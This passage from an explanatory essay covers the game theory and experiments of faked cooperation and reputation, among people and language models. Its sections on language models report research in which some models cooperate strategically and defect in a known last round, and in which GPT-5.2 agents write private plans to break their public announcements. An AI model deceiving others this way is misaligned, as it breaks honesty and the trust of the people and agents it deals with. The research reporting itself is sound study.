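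The suspicious observer did worse than the naive one against a simple bargainer, because it expected a calculating opponent and had no model of such a simple one. The bargainer's opening offers were too low for a deceiver posing as a random sender, so the observer concluded that they really were random and accepted most of them. A naive observer would have refused until the offers rose, in some cases to about half the unit. But the bargainer raised its offers only after a refusal, so the suspicious observer never saw the evidence that would have corrected its mistake.

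## What people and AI agents do in experiments

Most of the agents and observers described so far have been formulas or programs with motives set by their designers. An experimenter studying people or language models sees only their moves, so the natural place to look for pretence is the last round, when a good reputation can no longer help the player.

A defection in the last round doesn't prove that the earlier cooperation was fake. The player may sincerely want to return cooperation but now expect the other side to defect, or it may have made a mistake. A language model may also have reacted to the wording of its instructions. The experiments below differ mainly in how many of these explanations they can rule out.

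### Borrowers with known payoffs

Camerer and Weigelt had people play the eight-round lending game many times. Because they had set each borrower's payoffs, they knew which borrowers stood to gain by defaulting. If such a borrower repays early loans and then defaults on a late one, that looks like mimicry.

Play roughly matched the theory's predictions, except that borrowers repaid more often, and kept repaying until later in the game, than predicted. Camerer and Weigelt explain this by the "homemade" probability of .17 that lenders seemed to add to the announced chance that a borrower was honest. This added probability makes a good reputation easier to keep, so a selfish borrower has reason to protect it for longer.

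The experiment can't show whether lenders were right to be so trusting, because it controls borrowers' payoffs but not their attitudes. A borrower with selfish payoffs may repay an early loan out of kindness or to get the next one. The .17 figure is also inferred from the play it is meant to explain. When other economists repeated the game with different payoffs for borrowers, behavior changed in a direction the theory didn't predict, and homemade trust couldn't explain the change.

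### Partners, strangers and a computer

Andreoni and Miller (1993) varied whether people could build a reputation in *Rational Cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) describe the design in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Everyone made 200 choices. One group played 20 ten-round games, keeping the same partner throughout each game, and another played 200 single rounds with changing partners. Two more groups played the ten-round games with some chance of facing a computer that used tit-for-tat, 50% in one group and 0.1% in the other.

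Strangers can't benefit from a reputation, so any cooperation among them must come from kindness or confusion. By the end of the session, strangers cooperated less than 30% of the time. In each of the other three groups, more than 60% of people cooperated in the first round and more than half still did for at least six rounds, but fewer than 10% cooperated in the tenth. Cooperation was highest in the group with a 50% chance of meeting the computer, which is consistent with the tit-for-tat model of Kreps and colleagues. The group with a 0.1% chance did not differ significantly from the group with ordinary partners.

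Andreoni and Miller conclude that people build reputations and also bring some "homemade altruism" to the experiment. But they compare groups, so they can't tell which people were pretending. A person who cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth may have been faking, or may have feared betrayal. The sample is also small, since the fixed-partner data that Embrey and colleagues reanalyze come from 14 people in one session.

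A later result fits the reputation theory less well. Embrey and colleagues report that Cox and colleagues (2015) showed first movers how their partners had behaved in an earlier experiment. If cooperation depends on doubt about the partner's type, removing much of that doubt should reduce cooperation, yet people cooperated more. Cox and colleagues suggest that people play tit-for-tat up to a round they have chosen in advance and then defect, without thinking through what the other player will do.

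### Choosing for the last round in advance

*Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* (Reuben and Suetens, 2011) presents a way to separate pretenders from fearful reciprocators. The experiment had 180 participants, 60 of them in the main version. In each round, a first mover (the observer) cooperated or defected, and then a second mover (the agent) replied. Mutual cooperation paid each player 22, and mutual defection paid each 15. If only one player defected, the defector got 33 and the cooperator got 10. After every round, the game continued with probability 0.6.

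Before they knew whether the game would continue, both players chose one move in case it continued and one in case it ended. Second movers also chose separate replies to cooperation and defection. A random draw then determined which choices counted. Because second movers chose a last-round reply to a partner who had already cooperated, fear of betrayal could not explain defecting in that reply. A changed estimate of the partner could not explain it either, because each player chose for both cases at the same time.

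| Second mover's plan | If the game continues | In the last round | Share of plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | defect | defect | 44% |
| Build a reputation | copy the first mover | defect | 33% |
| Reciprocate sincerely | copy the first mover | copy the first mover | 6% |
| Always cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | 5% |
| Other | mixed | mixed | 13% |

Reputation builders made 57% of second movers' cooperative moves. These plans also show that repaying cooperation once is weak evidence that a second mover would do so in the last round. An observer that knew the table's underlying figures would put the chance of that at 21% before seeing any move, and should raise it only to 29% after seeing the second mover repay cooperation once while the game continued.

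Reuben and Suetens calculate that faking cooperativeness to build a reputation earned an average of 48.0 points, while always defecting earned 48.1. First movers who met cooperation cooperated 79% of the time in the next round if the game was going to continue, compared with 28% for those who met defection. But only 19% of first movers chose to cooperate in a last round, so a pretender seldom had a cooperator to betray. The stakes were also set close to the point where betraying at once and betraying later earn the same. By the formula for delayed betrayal, an agent that gains 11 by defecting and loses 7 in each later round should betray at once if δ, the chance of continuing, is below 11/18, or .61. In this experiment it was .60.

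The design also shows that a fall in cooperation can be misleading. Cooperation dropped by 32.9 percentage points in the last round. Reuben and Suetens attribute 18.6 points of this, more than half, to first movers who expected betrayal and protected themselves. They attribute another 13.6 to second movers who had been cooperating strategically, and 0.8 to second movers reacting to the extra defections. The motives of those first movers remain unclear, because a selfish player and a friendly one who feared betrayal would both defect.

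Random error probably doesn't explain the second movers' plans. Of those who chose a plan with no last-round cooperation, 89% chose one again in the next round. Cooperation rates were also similar in two control groups that learned before each round whether it was the last. But the table covers only 30 second movers, who played a single game lasting 2.73 rounds on average.

Experiments with more games may reveal more people who cooperate sincerely. According to Embrey and colleagues, Mao and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. About 40% never defected first, even though this significantly reduced their payoffs. Someone only pretending to be cooperative would have learned to defect in the tenth round long before the 400th game.

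### What observers expect near the end

Pretenders gain most when observers don't foresee the end of the pretence. To measure what observers expect, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, had 302 people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, either for exactly eight rounds or with a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. From the fifth game on, people also stated the probability that their partner would cooperate in the current round, and earned more on average if they reported it honestly.

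Their expectations were quite accurate and depended on whether the game had a known end as well as on the partner's record. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, people in the eight-round games put the chance of cooperation in the last round below 60%. After the same record in games with no known end, they put the chance of cooperation above 95%. An observer that learned only from past moves, like the naive observer in the earlier examples, would have given the same estimate in both cases.

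People were still a little too trusting. Among pairs that had always cooperated, they overestimated cooperation in the seventh round by 13 percentage points and foresaw only 60% of the late fall in cooperation. This error matters because the decision is close. An agent that defects against a cooperator in round seven gets 63 instead of 51. If this makes the observer defect in round eight, the agent gets 39 in that round instead of the 63 it could have earned by waiting until then to defect. Waiting is better only if the probability that the observer would have cooperated in round eight is above 1/2. Slight optimism can therefore keep a selfish player cooperating for one more round. Aoyagi and colleagues estimate that 80% of people responded sensibly to their beliefs but cooperated more than would have earned them the most.

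With experience, people defected earlier in one experiment and later in another. Selten and Stoecker (1986) studied 25 ten-round games and found that the round in which players planned to first defect averaged 9.2 in the 13th game and 7.4 in the last. Embrey and colleagues caution that this average covers a changing set of players. In Andreoni and Miller's fixed-partner group, the first defection moved from before round two to after round five. These two experiments used different payoffs and measured the first defection differently. Kagel and McGee (2016) read teammates' messages to each other and found that teams tried to defect one round before their opponents but overlooked that the opponents might be planning the same.

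Some observers are also easier to keep fooled. In *Beliefs, learning, and personality in the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Gill and Rosokha (2020) had 394 people play 25 games and complete a survey on trust. Trusting people became more cooperative than the others as they played, though they hadn't started out that way. This was because they responded more strongly when a partner cooperated, while less trusting people responded more strongly when a partner didn't. A pretender that mixes kind moves with occasional betrayals should therefore do better against trusting people, although Gill and Rosokha did not test this.

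### Language models with a known last round

Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, can play the same games from a written description. Affonso tested 25 of them on 38 games in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). The prompt gave the rules, all previous moves and the total number of rounds, usually ten, and labelled the moves with neutral letters. The most advanced models played against fixed programs, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and tit-for-tat. The table shows how often three models cooperated in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

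| Model | Round 1 | Round 10 | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 99–100% | 57% | 93% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 87% | 0% | 78% | 3% |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | under 3% | under 3% | 2% | 1% |

Gemini 3 Pro behaved like the reputation builders in Reuben and Suetens's experiment. It cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten. A changed estimate of the opponent can't explain the drop, since one opponent was a program that had cooperated in every round. Affonso also found that the Gemini 3 models, in the reasoning they wrote before moving, often mentioned trust and reputation through round nine and then switched to words like "strategic" and "defect".

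This is good evidence that the cooperation was strategic, but weaker evidence of deception, because the opponents were fixed programs with no beliefs to mislead. A selfish player that announced at the start that it would cooperate until round nine would have made the same moves.

Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation fell from nearly 100% to 57% in a known last round, but people typically cooperate only 10–20% of the time in such a round, so Affonso thinks the model may value cooperation for its own sake. The fall may not involve any betrayal, because some of its opponents always defected. If the model kept responding to cooperation and defection at its usual rates, it would cooperate 57% of the time when 59% of its opponents had just cooperated. Affonso concedes that the model may instead not be inclined to reason backward from the end. Its play would look the same whether it declined an opportunity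 to cheat or didn't notice one.

An agent that faked friendliness to exploit these models would get different results from each. Claude Opus 4.6 would cooperate in return, and GPT-5 Nano would play the same either way. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 14% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 22% after one defected, so seeming friendly to it would be counterproductive.

Observations of one model may not apply to another game or to the model's next version. Models that cooperated about 70% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma demanded no less than other models when bargaining. Between generations of small OpenAI models, cooperation fell from 50% (GPT-4o Mini) to 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano), while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8% to 57%. Even the figures for one version are rough, because each of the most advanced models played each combination of game and opponent only once.

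### Ruling out errors and wording

A defection in round eight may also be a delayed result of something in round three. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a finding by Akata and colleagues (2023) that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, switched permanently to defection after a single bad experience. Someone who compared only GPT-4's early and late cooperation rates might mistake an unforgiving reciprocator for a player that had been faking a cooperative attitude.

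One remedy is to tell the player the opponent's rule, so that there is nothing to infer. *Facing the Grim Truth* does this with people, who play against robots that cooperate until the player first defects and then always defect. Some people cooperated and then defected, perhaps trying to betray the robot just before the game ended. Others defected first and cooperated later, which is plainly a mistake because the robot had already stopped cooperating for good. Counting the second group gives an idea of how common errors are, and so how many apparent betrayals might also be errors.

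Wording is a greater problem with language models, because a sentence in the prompt can supply the motive that the experiment is meant to discover. Affonso planned to vary the cover stories, goals and personalities in the prompts but didn't do so on a large scale. Changing the sentence about when the game ends would be the most informative. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) uses prompts that can describe the same game as either endless or lasting an exact number of rounds. Its prompts also instruct each agent to place no value on the welfare of others in itself. This sets the agent's attitude to 0 by instruction, much as Camerer and Weigelt set it by payoffs. Both methods have the same weakness, which is that the player may not adopt the attitude it was given.

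*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports a 15-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), in which models could also send each other messages. They cooperated 89–95% of the time through the last round. The paper's first version compared this with the theory for a game with a known end, which predicts no cooperation. But as the revised version points out, the prompts never told the models when the game would end, so that theory didn't apply. A selfish model would also have had a reason to keep cooperating in such a game, so sustained cooperation can't show whether a model is being kind or strategic.

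In *FAIRGAME* (2025), agents that knew the number of rounds did better, receiving lower penalties than agents that didn't.

### Private plans and public promises

Shi and colleagues tried to detect deception before the agents moved. They put five language-model agents in a group, and each agent wrote a private plan stating what it would do and what it would announce. The agents then made their announcements in turn and chose their moves. After every round, each agent rated its trust in the others from 1 to 5. Each group played one of six games for ten rounds. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

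An agent that announces one move and makes another may have planned to do so, which means it misstated its intention, or it may have changed its estimate of the others after hearing them. In the Diner's Dilemma, where five people split a bill equally and each is tempted to order the expensive dish, GPT-5.2 broke its word 96.7% of the time, and in more than 96% of these cases it had already planned to. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless somebody makes a sacrifice, the same model broke its word 10% of the time in the first round and 33–38% by the fifth. Only 4.5% of those broken promises had been planned. GPT-5.2 seems to have backed out opportunistically when it saw that others would volunteer.

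Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the plans, which are text the models produced, may not reflect what determined the moves. Asking separately for an intended move and an intended announcement may also suggest to a model that the two could differ.

A false announcement can hide cooperation as well as selfishness. In the Diner's Dilemma, groups of Llama 4 Maverick agents broke their word 98.4% of the time, but they did so by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. They made themselves look greedier than they were, and each averaged 2.99, close to the 3.00 that full cooperation brings. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents ordered the expensive dish and got 2.00 each. To tell whether an agent is faking friendliness, an experimenter has to check who benefits from the lie as well as whether the agent's words match its move.

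The GPT-5.2 agents noticed this and rated each other between 1.0 and 1.2 for trust throughout the Diner's Dilemma. Their payoff of 2.00 was exactly what they would have got by being openly selfish. Claude Opus 4.6 changed in the opposite way to a pretender. It broke every promise in the first round of that game, before it had seen any results, but only 6% in the second and 12–28% in later rounds. Trust among the Claude agents rose from 1.00 to 2.92.

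Each of these groups contained copies of one model. When Shi and colleagues mixed models, some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as empty talk. The resulting payoff differences appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten, so the agents that earned less didn't learn to protect themselves in that time.

Records of past behavior may help language models less than expected. *CoopEval* (2026) compared ways of sustaining cooperation and found that letting agents see a partner's reputation worked significantly less well than having the same agents meet repeatedly. Additional information about a partner's past did more harm than good. The models' responses often expressed uncertainty about the others' intentions, and the models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no record. An agent that gives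 up some of its payoff to build a good reputation may therefore be worse off than a newcomer when it faces such observers.

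## What deception does to cooperation in the long run

Experiments last hours or weeks, which is too short to show whether an agent can keep a false reputation indefinitely or whether pretenders eventually replace sincere partners. We have to rely on theory for those questions.

### How noise wears down a false reputation

In the lending game, one default exposed a selfish borrower, so it had to repay every loan to keep its reputation. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) prove that an agent eventually loses any false reputation when observers see only noisy signals of its moves.

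In their example, one agent meets a series of observers who each play once:

| | Observer trusts | Observer holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | agent 2, observer 3 | agent 0, observer 2 |
| **Agent defects** | agent 3, observer 0 | agent 1, observer 1 |

An ordinary agent gains 1 by defecting, whatever the observer does. An observer does better to trust if it puts the chance of cooperation above 1/2. Observers never see the agent's move, only a good or bad signal. Say that the signal is good 80% of the time after cooperation and 20% of the time after defection. The observers think the agent might be a committed type that always cooperates. The proof then runs roughly as follows:

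1. Suppose an ordinary agent could keep some reputation for commitment forever. The observers' estimate would eventually settle at a level above 0.
2. It can settle there only if new signals no longer help to tell the types apart. The observers must therefore expect an ordinary agent to cooperate just as a committed one would.
3. Observers who expect this trust the agent, and one bad signal hardly changes their minds.
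4. An ordinary agent can therefore defect, gain 1 and lose almost nothing.
5. If it does so regularly, bad signals become more common and the observers can tell the types apart after all. This contradicts step 2, so the reputation can't have lasted.

The agent gives in to temptation because a single bad signal barely weakens the observers' belief that it is committed. Suppose the observers are 99% sure that the agent is committed, and expect an ordinary agent to defect in 5% of rounds. A committed agent then produces a bad signal with probability .20 and an ordinary one with probability .23, so a bad signal lowers their estimate only from .990 to .989. But an agent that really defects in 5% of rounds produces good signals 77% of the time instead of 80%. After about 1,700 rounds, that difference will typically have lowered the observers' estimate to 50%. If the agent defects in 20% of rounds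 and the observers expect that rate from an ordinary agent, this takes about 115 rounds.

The theorem requires that every signal can follow every move, so that no single signal proves a defection, and that a long enough record reveals how the agent has been playing. The observer must also have only one best reply to the behavior the agent imitates, and an ordinary agent must prefer to depart from that behavior. If observers see every move exactly, an agent can keep a false reputation forever, because the first defection would expose it, which deters it from defecting. Noise makes each defection safer, so the agent defects more often, and its record eventually exposes it.

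Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee for patient agents still holds, because it concerns the agent's discounted payoff from the start of the game, and a false reputation can last long enough to secure that payoff. The reputation is lost later, so observers may care about when they play the agent, as Cripps and colleagues point out.

Cooperation can continue after the agent loses its reputation. Play approaches one of several equilibria of the game in which everyone knows that the agent is ordinary. In the worst, the agent always defects, the observers hold back and each player gets 1. In another, which involves no deception, the agent cooperates at random in half the rounds when δ is .9. Observers always trust it after a good signal and trust it about 7% of the time after a bad one. The agent then averages up to 1.67 and the observers 1.50, well below the 2 for the agent and 3 for the observers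 that cooperation and trust in every round would give.

Cripps and colleagues suggest that a theory of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing observers' uncertainty about the agent, such as a chance that its type changes. An observer that allows for such changes is harder to betray, as in the earlier example with a 2% chance of a new agent, but it also gives an agent with a bad record a reason to start pretending again.

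### When a sincere agent avoids the right action

A sincere agent can also damage cooperation by trying to look good. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) models a mechanic who alone can tell whether a motorist's car needs a new engine or a tune-up. In the model, the mechanic's concern with looking good to motorists destroys all the gains from trade.

In an example with invented numbers, half of all cars need a new engine and the other half need a different repair. The motorist's payoff is 1 for the right repair, −2 for the wrong one and 0 for staying away. A sincere mechanic shares the motorist's payoff, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later motorists see which repair the mechanic made, but not whether it was the right one.

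Even if sincere mechanics always made the right repair, motorists would avoid a mechanic whose chance of being bad was above 2/3. A tune-up proves that a mechanic is sincere, but each new engine doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad, because bad mechanics always fit one and sincere mechanics do so half the time. If motorists already put the chance above 1/2, a sincere mechanic who fits an engine will lose every future customer.

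Suppose such a mechanic gets a car that needs an engine, and δ is .9. Fitting the engine earns the mechanic 1 now and nothing afterwards. A useless tune-up loses 2 now but earns 1 in every later round, for a total of 7, so the mechanic does the tune-up. Motorists foresee this. A mechanic who never fits engines is wrong half the time, which makes a visit worth −.50, so motorists avoid any mechanic whose chance of being bad is above 1/2. But then a mechanic whose chance is between 1/3 and 1/2 would also lose all future business by fitting one engine. That mechanic does the tune-up for the same reason, so motorists stay away there too. The argument repeats for chances between 1/5 and 1/3, and so on down, until any suspicion at all is enough to stop trade.

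This mechanic has a friendly attitude and wants motorists to recognize it. The only proof available is a repair that harms half of them.

In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2004) identify two main conditions for this collapse. Observers must be free to stay away, and every action that would make them want to take part must have some chance of looking like a bad agent's. Reputation need not do harm if observers think it likely enough that the agent is committed to the right behavior. Ely and Välimäki show that players can avoid the loss when they are all long-lived. A regular customer, for instance, might risk one visit to learn something useful for the next.

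Forgetting doesn't solve the problem if motorists ignore everything before some date. According to *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, a long memory still ruins trade, because one refusal to hire leads to another. A short memory prevents this only because motorists never learn enough to change their decisions.

An agent that already has a bad reputation may have no reason to improve. Levine (2021) describes an equilibrium in which such a player is dishonest and so keeps its bad reputation.

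### Honest people with visible signs

So far, we have treated the agent's true attitude as fixed. But over generations, or when people copy whoever does well, attitudes that earn more become more common. For kindness to last, kind people then have to earn at least as much as selfish people who pretend to be kind.

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, argues that having a conscience can benefit a person. Blushing may expose a lie, but people more readily trust someone they know blushes. For this to work, the sign must be hard to fake. Uno (2021), reviewing Frank's model in Japanese, compares honest people to the monarch butterfly, which is poisonous and has wing markings that warn off predators. The viceroy has similar markings without the poison. The two can coexist because the viceroy's markings are an imperfect copy and inspecting them closely takes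 effort.

In Uno's worked example, people pair up once for a joint venture. Two honest partners get 3 each, and two cheats get 2 each. If a cheat meets an honest partner, the cheat gets 4 and the partner gets 1. Anyone can instead choose a limited venture that requires no trust and yields 2. Anyone who inspects a partner loses .25.

Suppose first that inspection never fails, and let h be the share of honest people. An honest person who inspects finds an honest partner and gets 2.75. One who takes a partner at random gets 3h + (1 − h), or 1 + 2h, on average. These payoffs are equal at h = .875. Below that share, honest people inspect and get 2.75, while the cheats they avoid get 2, so honesty spreads. Above it, nobody inspects, and a cheat gets 2 + 2h, which is 1 more than an honest person gets. Selection therefore pushes the honest share towards 87.5% from both sides. If inspection cost .50,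 selection would push the share towards 75%. *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, from Living Economics, likewise concludes that a higher cost of detecting character means more defectors.

But in Frank's model, inspection is fallible. It reveals a score, which follows a bell curve centred on 3 for honest people and on 2 for cheats. Both curves have a spread of about 1 and end 2 units either side of the centre. More than a tenth of honest people score above 4, which no cheat can. Everyone wants a partner with a high score, so people end up with partners who score about the same as they do.

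An honest person risks the full venture only if the partner's chance P of being honest satisfies

3P + (1 − P) − .25 ≥ 2, that is, P ≥ .625.

When honest people are rare, those with unmistakable scores still find each other and get 2.75, so honesty spreads, but cheats do better once honest people are very common. Uno finds that the honest share settles between 50% and 60%, and a finer calculation gives about 58%. Both types then average about 2.26, compared with 3 if everyone were honest and 2 if nobody were. Only about 47% of people enter the full venture, including roughly a fifth of the cheats, whose faces happen to look honest enough.

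When signs are fallible, cheaper inspection doesn't necessarily lead to more honesty. If inspection were free, the honest share would fall to about 52%, although the average payoff would rise to 2.39. Honest people would accept doubtful partners whom they now turn away, and cheats would gain more from this than honest people would.

Binmore (2006) is sceptical that people can reliably signal their dispositions, whether by involuntary facial expressions or other means. If he is right, the bell curves for honest people and cheats coincide, and inspection is useless. Cheats would then become more common until they made up half the population, after which no honest person would risk the full venture.

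### The secret handshake

A signal that doesn't lower the sender's payoff can also help cooperation start. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, considers games with several evolutionarily stable strategies, which are ways of playing that rare newcomers can't outdo once everyone has adopted them. If a population has settled on a low-payoff strategy, newcomers can escape it by using such a signal as a secret handshake.

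Suppose two people can hunt a stag together and get 4 each, or hunt hares separately and get 2 each. Someone who hunts a stag alone gets 0. In a population of hare hunters, newcomers who recognize each other by a handshake can hunt stags together and hunt hares when they meet anyone else. They get 4 from each other and 2 from the rest, so they spread until everybody hunts stags. An imitator who gives the handshake and then hunts hares gets 2 instead of 4, so he gains nothing by faking.

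The Prisoner's Dilemma offers no such protection. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), newcomers who cooperate only after a handshake get 3 from each other and 1 from everyone else, so they spread at first. An imitator who gives the handshake and then defects gets 5 from each newcomer, so imitators spread faster, until only they are left. A new handshake could start the process again, but it would attract imitators too.

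### How visible attitudes have to be

Blushes and handshakes can make an attitude visible. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) models visibility as the probability that a player sees a partner's preferences. Players choose moves according to their own preferences, but their real payoffs determine which preferences spread. If everyone can see a partner's preferences, only efficient outcomes can be stable. If nobody can, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with the real payoffs, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

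Suppose everyone likes to return cooperation for cooperation and defection for defection, and recognizes a selfish partner with probability p. They cooperate unless they recognize a selfish partner, so they get 3 from each other. A rare selfish newcomer gets 1 if its partner recognizes it and 5 otherwise, which averages 5 − 4p. The newcomer does worse than everyone else if p is above 1/2. Even then, people who always cooperate also get 3, so they can multiply unnoticed and make the population easier to exploit.

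Visible preferences can survive selection even when they are hostile. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to Maximize If You Must*, show that in almost every game, some distortion of a player's real payoffs benefits that player because opponents respond to it. Selection for higher payoffs therefore won't remove such distortions. In Chicken, visible hostility raises a driver's payoff, just as bluffing did, so it spreads until two-thirds of drivers are hostile. Everyone is then worse off than if all were indifferent.

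The ability to hide preferences can evolve too. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* describes a possible arms race between people who detect others' intentions and people who manipulate what others detect. The race might end in a standoff or give one side a lasting advantage.

Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, model people who each have preferences and a level of cunning, which is costly. In some meetings, the more cunning person deceives the other about their own preferences and intentions. In the rest, both see each other's preferences. They find that essentially only efficient outcomes can be stable. Under some further assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable exactly when a person's gain from departing from it would be less than the effective cost of deception.

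In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose cunning lowers a player's payoff by k per meeting and succeeds with probability q. A deceiver who behaves like everyone else when the trick fails averages 3 + 2q − k. Deception spreads if this is more than the 3 from mutual cooperation, which happens when k < 2q. At q = .5, cooperation is safe if k is more than 1. If k is less than 1, mutual cooperation isn't stable, but neither is mutual defection, because it is inefficient, so the population may never settle down.

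### What the pretender has to copy

Imitation keeps cooperation going in the lending game and destroys it among people who rely on a handshake. The difference is whether the thing a pretender copies is worth anything to the observer:

| What the pretender copies | Value to the observer | Cooperation that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Repaying loans, over eight rounds | 40 per loan | Certain for three rounds, then less and less likely |
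| Cooperation that observers see through noise | 3 instead of 0 when they trust | May last a long time, then falls to what observers can get from a known selfish agent |
| Tune-ups | −.50 on average | None |
| An honest face, with inspection costing .25 | Nothing | 47% of people enter the full venture |
| A free handshake in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Nothing | None, after a temporary rise |

An agent that fakes kindness by acting kindly still helps the observer for as long as it has enough future business to protect, just as a repaid loan is worth the same whatever the borrower's motives. This requires observers to see moves clearly enough to punish a lapse, and to trust the agent enough at the start to give it a chance to act kindly. Signals such as smiles and handshakes matter more when people meet only once. They support cooperation only if an agent would lose more by faking them than it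 would gain by betrayal, or if, as in the stag hunt, betrayal gains nothing.

Making it harder to fake honesty can therefore help or hurt honest people. When people meet only once, it protects the honest from imitators. In the lending game, where a third of borrowers are honest, it would stop all trade, even with honest borrowers, because lenders make the first loans only if they expect selfish borrowers to pretend to be honest.
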